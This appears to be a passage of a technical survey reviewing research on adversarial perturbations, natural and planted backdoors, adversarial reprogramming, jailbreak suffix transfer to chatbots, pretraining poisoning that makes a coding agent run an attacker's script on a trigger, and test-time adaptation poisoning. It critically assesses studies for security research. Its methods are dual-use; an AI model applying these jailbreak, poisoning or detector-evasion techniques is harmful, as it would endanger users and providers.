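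Experiments on real networks confirm that UAPs are hard to eliminate by fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F on a mixture of clean images and images carrying one of ten precomputed UAPs. A new UAP, calculated for the fine-tuned network, still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure on the fine-tuned network, the rate rose to 80.0%. Some later methods certify that no change below a given size can alter a model's answer. These methods protect against both UAPs and backdoor triggers within that size, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that they do not protect against a trigger such as a name or a real object in the scene.

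### UAPs as triggers

Some attacks combine the two methods by taking a perturbation that already partly works and training the victim's model to respond to it fully. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) does this without changing any labels, which fits a victim who collects pictures from the internet and pays people to label them. The attacker knows the victim's training set and may alter about 1% of it, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 255-point scale in the main experiments.

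The attacker first trains a surrogate and calculates a UAP that makes it classify images of one class as another, for example sharks as cocks. The attacker then adds this UAP to some training pictures of cocks, which keep their correct label. A network trained on these pictures may learn to associate the UAP with cocks, and will then misclassify sharks that carry it. But the network may also ignore the UAP, because the pictures contain plenty of real features of cocks.

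In tests on handwritten digits, this simple version succeeded 78.72% of the time on average, and for some pairs of digits only about a quarter of the time. Lederer and colleagues therefore adjusted each poisoned picture to minimise

1 − cos(g_v, g_a)

g_v is the gradient of the victim's ordinary training loss on the poisoned pictures, and g_a is the gradient of the loss the attacker wants to reduce. Both are calculated on the surrogate. When the two gradients point the same way, each training step that fits the poisoned pictures also makes the trigger more effective. The average success rate on digits rose to 97.03%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 82.43% to 90.65% for ResNet-18, and reached about 98.5% for VGG-11 and MobileNet-V2.

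Those CIFAR-10 results assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. When the surrogate had a different architecture, the success rate ranged from 32.44% to 95.56%, depending on the pair of networks. In a small trial with larger photographs, on one pair of classes, it was 76%.

Lederer and colleagues ran the same poisoning procedure with two triggers of equal size, an arbitrary colourful patch and a patch they had optimised as a UAP. The optimised patch did better by 45.76 percentage points on average. It seems much easier to strengthen a weakness the network already has than to create a new one, at least when the attacker can't change the labels.

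Such a trigger gives an intermediate result on the counterfactual test. The attacker designed it to fool an unpoisoned network, so it would have worked on one to some extent, and the reported success rates overstate what the poisoning achieved. Lederer and colleagues plot the unpoisoned rate as a baseline in one chart, and anyone assessing such an attack should subtract it. The attack also needs access to training data. Queries could help the attacker find the perturbation, but they wouldn't put the altered pictures into the victim's training set.

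### UAPs as detectors

Defenders can also use the resemblance to detect backdoors. A backdoor creates a shortcut from every class to the attacker's target, so a perturbation that pushes images into the target class can be unusually small. To find such shortcuts, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, use a few hundred clean images to calculate a UAP for each class that moves images into it. They then refine each UAP to concentrate on the pixels that matter most and add up its size over the whole image. If one class needs a far smaller perturbation than the rest, they conclude that the model has a backdoor targeting that class. In one backdoored ResNet-18, the perturbation for the target class had a size of 4.49, against an average of 53.76 for the other classes.

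Universal Soldier flagged 98 of 100 backdoored ResNet-18 models and none of 50 clean ones on CIFAR-10, and 44 of 45 backdoored models on a ten-class set of larger photographs. The older detector Neural Cleanse, which also looks for small triggers but starts its search from a random pattern, did nearly as well on these simple patches, flagging 93 of 100 and 44 of 45. Universal Soldier also flagged all 15 models backdoored by an attack whose trigger changes with each image and can cover all of it, while Neural Cleanse flagged none of them.

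The calculation requires gradients, so a model's owner or buyer can run it, but someone with only query access can't. Xu and colleagues can't apply the counterfactual test directly because they have no clean copy of the suspect model. Instead, they compare its classes with one another and treat an unusually small perturbation as evidence of tampering. That inference fails if training without tampering has produced a model in which an equally small perturbation moves inputs into some class, a weakness known as a natural backdoor.

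An attacker who expects such a search can train the network to evade it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a third term to the training loss that made their network resist the small perturbations Neural Cleanse looks for. The smallest trigger Neural Cleanse could then find was larger than the one it found for a clean network, although the real trigger still worked 99.94% of the time. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Universal Soldier relies on the same difference in size, so similar training might well defeat it. Neither method would be likely to find a backdoor that responds to a name in a review, since both search for a pattern of pixels that works on every image.

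## Can queries uncover a backdoor that nobody planted?

Ordinary training can leave a model with triggers that no attacker planted, a weakness researchers call a natural backdoor. An attacker with query access could look for natural backdoors, but most of the known ones were found through searches with direct access to the model. Cerreta and Costa make the boldest claim to have found one through queries alone, but what they found arguably isn't a backdoor.

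### Triggers in honestly trained models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models from public sources, including 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers. By their definition a model has a backdoor, planted or natural, if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and some fixed transformation g meets two conditions:

F(g(x)) = t for most of the inputs x that the attacker wants misread

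Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Φ measures distance, and h converts an input into whatever the researcher wants to limit, such as its pixels or visual style. β bounds this distance so that a person would still see the original class.

The simplest trigger is a patch, which replaces part of the image:

g(x) = (1 − m)x + mδ

The mask m picks the pixels to replace and δ gives their new values. The search adjusts m and δ to minimise, on average over some sample images,

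L(F(g(x)), t) + λR

where R is a penalty that rises steeply as the change approaches β. Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model and, for most kinds of trigger, 100 to 300 sample images.

They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found 65 at most. The image triggers fall into four classes, according to what the search keeps small. The percentages are averages over 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, taking the most successful trigger of each type for each classifier:

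- Number of changed pixels: patches succeeded 88.31% of the time, and composites, which mix in half of a picture from another class, 99.95%.
- Total change in pixel values: faint noise over the whole image reached 95.53%, but slight warping only 31.50%.
- Largest change to any one pixel: blended-in patterns reached 86.39%, and simulated reflections 79.72%.
- Change in visual style: a sunrise tint reached 89.78%, and photo filters 67.99%.

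One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a VGG-16 network give the chosen label to 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. Adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review reversed a classifier's output about 90% of the time. The composites are weaker evidence because they probably don't meet the condition on human perception. A person shown half an aeroplane joined to half a car might hesitate too.

Tao and colleagues separate natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) by scope. A natural backdoor has a target label, may be plainly visible and may act on style, none of which is true of a UAP as they define it. These differences are in what the search allows, and a UAP aimed at one label and confined to a small patch would satisfy both definitions. The counterfactual test doesn't distinguish the two, because both work on a model that no attacker has touched.

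### Natural backdoors in code models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for natural backdoors in language models that read and write program code. They contrast them with injected ones as follows:

| | Injected backdoor | Natural backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An adversary who poisons the data or the model | Biases in the training data |
| Trigger | Inserted tokens, dead code or patterns of syntax | Ordinary names in code that happen to correlate with a label |
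| Attacker | Needs access to the training pipeline | None needed |
| Activation | A pattern that the attacker controls | Tokens that occur naturally |
| Detection | Anomalies in the data or the model's behaviour | Hard to tell from legitimate features of code |
| Defence | Standard defences generally work | No dedicated defence |

Chen and colleagues tested 44 combinations of model, task and target. They renamed a variable or function in the code, using gradients to find the most damaging name. In defect detection, the new names flipped UniXcoder's prediction 62.30% of the time in one direction and 73.82% in the other. For CodeT5, the rates were 2.84% and 9.94%. In code summarization, the average success rates were 5.40% for StarCoder and 7.10% for DeepSeek-Coder, both larger models. By comparison, backdoors injected into the defect detectors worked almost every time. Chen and colleagues'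 description of natural backdoors as "prevalent" is therefore fair only if a trigger that works one time in twenty counts as a backdoor.

Some of the triggers are also less natural than they appear in the table. Renaming a variable "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT pass a defective piece of code, but "Choice" doesn't occur in the dataset, and a programmer is unlikely to type the whole name by accident. A more natural trigger is "filename", which appears in 3.66% of the samples in another dataset. Using it as a variable name moved an insecure snippet from sixth to second place in a code search.

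One experiment needed only query access to its target. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, summarize Java functions, then trained a small model to imitate its summaries. They searched the small model for triggers and tested them on GPT-3.5. One of the four intended effects carried over, with a success rate of 12%. Queries can therefore lead an attacker to a natural backdoor, but this is weak evidence that they lead to a useful one.

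### A search by queries alone

Cerreta and Costa instead consider an attacker who wants to make a deployed classifier do a second job that its owner never intended. The attacker can only query the model and can't see other people's queries.

The attacker writes a program, called a wrapper, that sits in front of the classifier. It applies the same mask to every image, submits the result, and translates the classifier's output into a label for the attacker's task. For example, to tell the letters A and B apart with a digit classifier, the wrapper might return "A" whenever the classifier outputs "4" and "B" whenever it outputs "8".

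A genetic search finds the mask:

1. Generate 32 random masks. Each one divides the image into rectangles and assigns a change, such as extra brightness, to each rectangle.
2. Apply every mask to 400 images from each group, query the classifier and score the mask.
3. Keep the four best masks, and produce the others anew by recombining good masks and making random changes.
4. Repeat for hundreds of generations, replacing a fifth of the images every 50 generations.

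Let μ_A be the average probability that the classifier gives to A's assigned label on masked images of A, and μ_B the same for B. The score is

‖(μ_A, μ_B)‖ − 0.02Z

where Z is larger for more complicated masks. If the norm is the usual Euclidean one, this formula has a weakness. A useless mask that sends every image to A's label has μ_A = 1 and μ_B = 0, and scores 1 before the penalty. A mask that gives each group its proper label with probability 0.7 scores only 0.99. Adding μ_A and μ_B would have ranked them correctly, at 1 and 1.4.

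The search still worked well on letters. The victim was a small network that read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. With the best mask, it sorted 2,000 new images of A and B with a balanced accuracy of 96.45%. Cerreta and Costa don't report its accuracy on unmasked letters, so it is unclear how much the mask contributed.

The other victim model was FalconsAI, a classifier that labels images "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Cerreta and Costa made it sort photographs of faces, running the search three times for each task. Guessing would score about 50%.

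| Task | Accuracy in three runs | Three masks voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Aged up to 25, or older | 65%, 64%, 64% | 68% |
| Male or female | 66%, 66%, 64% | 69% |

The results for each run add up to 500 images, although the text describes a validation set of 1,000. Even with 500, scores around 65% are well above chance, but they are too low to sort faces reliably.

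In 12 runs of the ethnicity task, every mask made the classifier label white faces "nsfw". Cerreta and Costa tentatively suggest that this may reflect a bias in the classifier's training data. But their scoring formula, as written, sets in advance which group should get which label, so the pattern may instead come from the search.

### Does the search need the model's weights?

The search changes some parts of a mask more often than others. It favours areas that matter most to the classifier, which it finds with saliency maps. For these Cerreta and Costa cite Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who define the saliency of a pixel as the size of the derivative

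∂S_c/∂x

where S_c is the classifier's score for class c. Simonyan and colleagues calculate it by back-propagation, which works backwards through the network's layers and so requires the weights. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) accordingly counts this among methods that need access to the model's internals. An attacker who can't look inside the model can't use it.

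The attack as described is therefore not fully black-box, but this looks fixable. An attacker could darken one square of an image at a time and measure how much the score changes. With a grid of 256 squares and 800 images, this would take about 205,000 queries, under 1% of the number used by the search. The attacker could also choose areas at random, since saliency only guides the search, though Cerreta and Costa report no run without it.

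The search also needs queries to return probabilities, which is still a form of query access. The paper says the digit classifier returns only labels, but the search's score uses the classifier's confidence in "4" and "8".

The number of queries needed is a more serious obstacle. Cerreta and Costa estimate up to about 26 million per mask. They ran FalconsAI on their own computer, where a search took about five hours at roughly 1,400 queries a second. A public service is unlikely to allow one customer that rate.

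### Adversarial reprogramming

Attackers could already make a classifier do a different job by altering its inputs. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) describes how networks trained to recognise objects in photographs can be made to count squares instead. The attacker places a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a larger pattern, called the adversarial program, and assigns a number to each of ten labels, so that "white shark", for example, means three squares. The attacker uses the same pattern for every picture and doesn't change the network's weights.

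Finding that pattern took gradients. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed the need for them. Writing f(W) for the loss with program W, they add a small random step βU and estimate the gradient from

((f(W + βU) − f(W)) / β) · U

averaged over many random directions U and multiplied by a constant. Each evaluation of f needs only the classifier's scores. They tried this on a commercial service that detected indecent images, turning it into a classifier of brain-scan data for autism. It reached 65.70% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%, after 24,000 queries costing $23.20.

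Cerreta and Costa say that reprogramming typically needs the model's internals or gradients, and claim to be the first to attack without access to training data or parameters. Tsai and colleagues, whose paper they don't discuss, had already done this on the same kind of target with about a thousandth of the queries. At the price Tsai and colleagues paid, 26 million queries would cost about $25,000. The tasks differ, so the query counts don't show which search is better.

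Cerreta and Costa also say that reprogramming uses a model's general capacity while their attack uses its latent biases. That distinction is hard to draw, because their digit classifier had no demographic bias to exploit and reprogramming also relies on what a network has learned. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), reprogramming usually fails on networks with random weights. Cerreta and Costa's masks do differ in form, as they are coarse blocks of colour and brightness. The masks' accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points when the researchers shifted, blurred, compressed or brightened the masked images.

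### Is it a backdoor?

Cerreta and Costa say that their attack activates a backdoor, although it installs nothing. The case for calling it a backdoor is that a fixed change to the input unlocks a function that the owner didn't intend and probably doesn't know about. The owner pays for the computing and may get the blame if someone uses the service to sort people by ethnicity. Tao and colleagues compare this with ordinary software, where a flaw is dangerous whether a programmer left it there by mistake or on purpose.

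That comparison supports calling the flaw a vulnerability, a term Tao and colleagues also use. A backdoor, in the sense that matters for tampering, is something an attacker has put into the system, and here the attacker has put nothing in. Queries don't change the frozen model, so nobody else's answers change, and the mask stays on the attacker's computer.

The attack doesn't fit even Tao and colleagues' broader definition, which requires a trigger to push most of the chosen inputs to one wrong label. A mask that sorts faces by ethnicity must instead send about half of them to each label. The classifier itself outputs only "normal" or "nsfw", and the wrapper translates those labels into ethnicities. "Reprogramming" describes this better, and "natural backdoor" is best kept for triggers like those Tao and colleagues found.

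Calling the weakness a "backdoor" may lead a defender to look for poisoned data or reinstall the model from a trusted copy, but the trusted copy has the same weakness. Retraining may not help either, since Tao and colleagues found that natural triggers in a network mostly survived retraining with different settings. They also note that natural backdoors lead scanners to flag clean models, so a buyer could wrongly accuse an honest supplier.

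A defender can train a model against natural triggers. Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on patches generated during training. The success rate of new patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%, but composites still worked every time. Chen and colleagues trained CodeBERT to ignore the triggers they had found, and the success rate in defect detection fell from 37.7% to 1.9%.

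To defend against reprogramming, the provider can limit queries and watch for long runs of similar images. Cerreta and Costa think these measures would make their search much harder, though they didn't test this. They would do less against the method of Tsai and colleagues, which needs only as many queries as a busy customer might send. Neither method alters the model, so the provider has to stop the misuse but doesn't have to repair the model.

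## Do universal perturbations and backdoors carry over to other models and later versions?

Researchers call both universal perturbations and backdoors "transferable", but in different senses. Transfer, in the strict sense, means that an input crafted against one model also works on another model trained separately. Inheritance means that a backdoor planted in one model survives in models derived from it, for example by fine-tuning. An attacker with only query access can exploit transfer, but inheritance requires that somebody first put the backdoor into the original model or its training data.

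Networks that learn similar tasks from similar data tend to rely on some of the same features, so a change that exploits a feature in one network may transfer to another. In the linear example, a second model with weights of the same size, agreeing in sign on 80% of the features, would still shift by 0.3 under the first model's UAP. A model derived from a backdoored one starts as a copy of all or part of it, and inherits the backdoor until further training changes the weights that produce it.

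For the counterfactual test, this means a trigger that also works on another model probably exploits a natural weakness, unless both models were trained on the same poisoned data or derived from the same tampered model.

### The claim that suffixes transfer

The nearest thing to a UAP for a chatbot is a suffix, a string of text that the attacker adds to the end of a request. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a universal suffix makes the chatbot comply with most of them. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found such suffixes automatically. Write x for the request, u for the suffix and t for an opening phrase that agrees to the request. The search minimises

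−log P(t | x + u)

because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the search replaces one token (a word fragment) at a time:

1. Start with an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens.
2. For each position, use the gradient to list the 256 replacements that look most likely to reduce the loss.
3. Draw 512 of these single replacements at random, run the model on each, and keep the best.
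4. Repeat for 500 steps.

To make the suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 different requests, bringing in a new request only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. To make it transfer, they also added up the losses from several models. These were versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, open chatbots whose weights anyone can download. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The figures are the percentages of requests with which each model complied:

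| Target | No suffix | Suffix made on Vicuna | Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column makes the attack look stronger than it is, because it allows four attempts at each request. Even so, a single suffix developed using other models got GPT-3.5 to comply with nearly half the requests. Claude 2 almost always refused.

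Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack did best on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna partly imitated its target, and the result is weaker evidence that the attack transfers to unrelated models. They also found that transfer peaked partway through the search and then declined, although the loss on the source models kept falling. The later steps seem to have exploited peculiarities of the source models.

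### A test on 13 open models

The 2023 results led many researchers to believe that these suffixes transfer reliably. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested that belief on 13 open models. (They call the suffixes "adversarial triggers", although the models contain no planted backdoor.) The developers of six of the models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had used preference tuning for safety, which trains a model to favour responses that people rated well over those they rated badly. The other seven had no such tuning, though several had learned to refuse by fine-tuning on example answers.

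Meade and colleagues used the same search and three of the same combinations of source models, and made three suffixes for each combination. They let each search run for up to 24 hours, well beyond the original 500 steps on average. Write S for the percentage of 25 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by a separate model, Llama-Guard. They scored each suffix as

max(0, S(with suffix) − S(without suffix))

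The subtraction matters because some models answer harmful requests without any suffix.

The average score was close to zero for all six preference-tuned models, whichever source models the suffixes came from. Some suffixes transferred to three models without preference tuning (MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B) but failed on another, OpenChat-3.5-7B. Two other attack methods, one of which produces fluent text, showed a similar pattern.

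When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings, they got similar rates on the four open models that both studies covered. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models.

They also made suffixes directly on the preference-tuned models, and these transferred no better, not even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion weights). But many of these suffixes barely worked on the model they were made on, so their failure on other models doesn't show much about transfer. Those made on the 13B version raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. The suffixes made on Vicuna are a better test, because Vicuna itself was easy to attack.

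Fine-tuned models were far less resistant to suffixes than preference-tuned models. After 100 steps of searching for a suffix directly on each model, the scores of five fine-tuned models had reached 40 or more, while two preference-tuned models were still at zero. One of the five was trained on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. It refused harmful requests without a suffix about as reliably as the preference-tuned models, but was much less resistant when a suffix was added.

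It is less clear that preference tuning explains the larger models' resistance. In the comparison that best isolated the training method, Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a small model (1.3 billion weights) on the same dataset, one by fine-tuning and the other by preference tuning. The two versions were about equally vulnerable. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference tuning to work well. But the larger models' resistance could also come from their training data, or from the long human testing that several of them had undergone.

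Results on newer models are mixed too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on a Qwen model than the reverse, and that success also varied with the request and the suffix. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports high transfer with a different search method, but its suffixes were made on Llama 2 and Vicuna and tested on other models of that generation. Overall, the evidence suggests that a suffix made on one model sometimes works on another, and the attacker has to try it to find out.

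### Latent backdoors

A backdoor may be lost when someone derives a new model from the compromised one. An ordinary backdoor links the trigger to an output label, and someone who adapts a classifier to a new task usually replaces the last layer, which produces the labels. After the BadNets model was adapted to Swedish traffic signs, the trigger only reduced its accuracy.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, got round this with what they call a latent backdoor. It links the trigger to the features inside the network that represent a particular person or object. They call the published model the teacher and the model that a victim derives from it the student. The victim copies the teacher's layers, adds a new last layer and trains on local data, usually keeping the early layers frozen. Suppose that the teacher recognises celebrities and that the attacker expects some company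 to adapt it to recognise its staff, including a certain employee. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect pictures of the employee and retrain the teacher with that person as an extra label.
2. Calculate a small coloured square Δ that makes pictures of other people produce features like the employee's at some internal layer k.
3. Adjust the teacher's weights to strengthen the effect.
4. Put the original last layer back, so that the employee no longer appears among the labels, and publish the model with the advice to freeze at least the first k layers.

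In the third step, the attacker minimises

L(F(x), z) + λ‖F_k(x + Δ) − φ‖²

where F_k is the output of layer k and φ is its typical output for the employee's pictures. The first term keeps the teacher accurate, and the second makes a marked picture of anyone look like the employee from layer k onwards.

The victim unknowingly completes the backdoor by training the student's new last layer on clean pictures of the employee, which links the employee's name to those features. A marked picture of a stranger produces nearly the same features, so the student gives it the same name. This holds however the victim trains the later layers, as long as the first k layers stay unchanged.

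In tests on four kinds of student model, the trigger worked on 96.6% of marked images of digits and on 100% of marked images of traffic signs, faces and irises. The attacker had at most 50 pictures of the target. With only one picture, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. On unmarked images, students of tampered teachers were slightly more accurate than students of clean teachers for digits, signs and irises, but less accurate for faces, at 91.8% against 97.4%. A victim who had a clean teacher for comparison might notice that drop.

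With a latent backdoor, the attacker also has less freedom than usual to choose the trigger. When random patterns replaced the calculated trigger, the attack on traffic signs succeeded less than 20% of the time. The attack also depends heavily on which layers the victim retrains. Yao and colleagues put a backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers in the face model, and the success rate fell to 0% when the student's training changed any earlier layer. Many victims can't use this defence freely, because they adapt an existing model when they have little data, and retraining many layers on little data lowers accuracy.

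### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Language-model developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to follow instructions and use tools, usually without freezing most of it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning that rewarded commands that solved the task. The simulated attacker could add documents to the pretraining text but knew nothing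 about these later stages.

When the trigger appears, the backdoored agent issues a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can rewrite the script whenever they like, so the same backdoor can do different damage over time. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The first was a row of unusual characters, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can turn up in a victim's own request if the victim works at Anthropic.

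Their main measure is Pass@32. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the malicious command. These are the results for the file-path trigger, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | Pass@32 after supervised fine-tuning | Pass@32 after preference tuning | Pass@32 after reinforcement learning | Single responses after reinforcement learning |
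|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |

Pass@32 suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success. It also makes a weak backdoor look strong. If a model issued the command in a random 5% of its responses to every prompt, its Pass@32 would be

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

The last column is closer to the attack success rate used for classifiers, and by that measure the backdoor in the largest model worked about half the time. The row of unusual characters did much worse, reaching 10.5% on Pass@32 in the largest model and 1.8% in single responses.

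The later training hardly weakened the backdoor, and supervised fine-tuning made it more effective. Straight after pretraining, the largest model's average Pass@32 was only 30.2%, because it hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. The developer's own clean training also makes a latent backdoor effective, but here supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning could change every weight, so frozen layers can't explain why the backdoor survived. Perhaps clean examples without the trigger did little to change the weights that responded to it. Hu and colleagues also used no weight decay in those two stages.

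Models pretrained without the poison never issued the command, with or without a trigger, which supports attributing the behaviour to the attacker. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger. Poisoned and clean models performed about equally well on ordinary tasks.

The success rate rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from a model with 4 billion weights. Results also varied a lot between runs. At 1.7 billion weights, the final Pass@32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

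The attack's success depended greatly on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. The successful ones stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix that mentioned the path and the command to run there. Imitation conversations, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, largely failed. In the largest model, they reached only 3.2% on Pass@32 with the file-path trigger and 0.0% with the unusual characters.

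Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrote what the model learned from the conversations because it was a habit of response, but never contradicted what it learned from the prose, which was more like a fact. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The prose was also more varied, with 50 styles against 20 for the conversations, which may explain some of the gap.

### Survival through a series of new tasks

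Some providers keep training the same model as new tasks arrive, which researchers call continual learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) presents two attacks for this setting. In the first, the victim trains on every task with tampered loss code like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's. Later versions don't really inherit this backdoor, because the code can renew it during each task. In the second, the attacker controls training for one task, and all later training is clean.

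The second attack relies on some neurons changing much less than others as a network learns new tasks. The attacker can't observe future training, so the attacker builds the backdoor into the neurons that matter most for the current task. Guo and colleagues found that these are largely the stable ones. When they put the backdoor into randomly chosen neurons instead, it began to fail at the next task.

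The second attack's average success rates ranged from 82% to 95% across 36 combinations of image dataset, network and learning method, and were at least 90% in 26 of them. In a direct comparison using one learning method, the attack averaged 90% over five tasks, while BadNets and two other older backdoors averaged 73% to 75%, and their success rates fell as the tasks went on.

These results probably overstate how well a backdoor would survive ordinary retraining, because continual-learning methods are designed to stop a network from forgetting earlier tasks. They penalise changes to important weights or replay old data, which can preserve the backdoor along with what the network learned from clean data.

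### When the provider updates or replaces the model

A query-only attacker can find a transferable perturbation by using an open model or querying the target. To plant a backdoor that other models inherit, an attacker has to tamper with something used to build the provider's model before the product is finished. In these studies, the attacker published a tampered teacher model, added documents to the pretraining text, or controlled part of the training.

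If the provider fine-tunes the current model on clean data, an existing perturbation may lose some of its effect, but the attacker can look for a new one, as the fine-tuning experiments with UAPs on VGG-F showed. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes made on a base model never worked on versions with a small set of extra trained weights. Those weights appear to be a defence against suffix attacks, so a routine update may not have the same effect. A backdoor's survival depends on whether the fine-tuning changes the weights that carry it. Changing one early layer removed the latent backdoor in the face model, while three stages of further training left the pretraining backdoor almost intact.

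Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor if the provider also gets rid of any poisoned data or tampered code, but a perturbation may still work on the retrained model. Switching to another company's model also removes the backdoor, unless the new model was built from the same tampered model or trained on the same poisoned text. A perturbation might still work on the new model or might fail completely, and the results of Meade and colleagues suggest that failure is common. If a perturbation stops working, the attacker can search for another with the same query access, but an attacker who loses a backdoor has to find another way to write to the model or its training data.

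## Can queries alter a model that adapts while it answers?

Yes, some models update themselves from the inputs they receive, so anyone who can send an input can change them. Researchers have lowered the accuracy of such models for every user by sending crafted images, and in one study the damage remained after the attacker stopped. None of the studies described here planted a trigger that kept working after the attacker stopped.

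### How the adaptation works

Image classifiers often do badly on pictures that differ from their training data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) measured this on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10. The network labelled 93.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 64.8% of pictures with simulated fog and 19.2% of pictures with very low contrast. Test-time adaptation is meant to recover the lost accuracy by updating part of the model from the unlabelled pictures that arrive during deployment. After 40 batches of 200 pictures, one such method, TENT, had raised accuracy to 85.4% on the foggy pictures and 84.3% on the low-contrast ones.

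A model that adapts this way changes while it answers, whereas a provider that retrains on user data does so later, on a schedule. It also receives no correct labels, unlike the models in the continual learning that Guo and colleagues studied.

TENT acts on the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. For a signal z, such a layer computes

γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights learned in training. A frozen model always uses the μ and σ of its training data. TENT instead does the following for each batch:

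1. Calculate μ and σ from the batch itself. If fog makes every picture paler, this helps to correct for it.
2. Label the pictures using these values.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of label j. Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when it spreads its probability over many labels.
4. Adjust γ and β slightly to lower the entropy, and use the new values for the next batch.

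Step 1 makes each user's answer depend on everyone else's pictures in the batch, but the effect ends with that batch. Step 4 changes the weights, so it gives queries a way to alter the model itself.

### One layer worked by hand

Suppose γ = 1, β = 0, and the model answers "yes" when the layer's output is positive. A batch contains 18 honest pictures, nine with z = 4 and nine with z = 6. The mean of z is 5 and its standard deviation is 1, so for a picture with z = 6 the layer outputs 1 and the model answers "yes".

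Now an attacker adds two pictures with z = 25. The mean rises to 140/20 = 7 and the standard deviation to about 6.1. The same honest picture now gives (6 − 7)/6.1, or about −0.16, and the answer becomes "no", although the attacker hasn't touched the picture or the weights. In the next batch, without the attacker's pictures, the mean is 5 again and the answer is "yes". This effect comes from simultaneous traffic, which the noninterference argument left out.

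The effect lasts longer if the model keeps a running average. Suppose that before answering each batch it replaces its stored mean m with 0.9m + 0.1 × (batch mean). Ten poisoned batches raise m from 5 to

7 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 6.30

After the attacker leaves, the next three honest batches bring m down to 6.17, 6.06 and 5.95, so pictures with z = 6 get the wrong answer in the first two batches and the right answer from the third onward. The attacker has changed the system for other users, but honest traffic undoes the change.

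### Attacks on users in the same batch

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model mislabel other users' pictures without altering those pictures. In each trial, they picked one picture from a batch of 200 and a wrong label for it, then used gradients to design malicious pictures that would make the model give the chosen picture that label.

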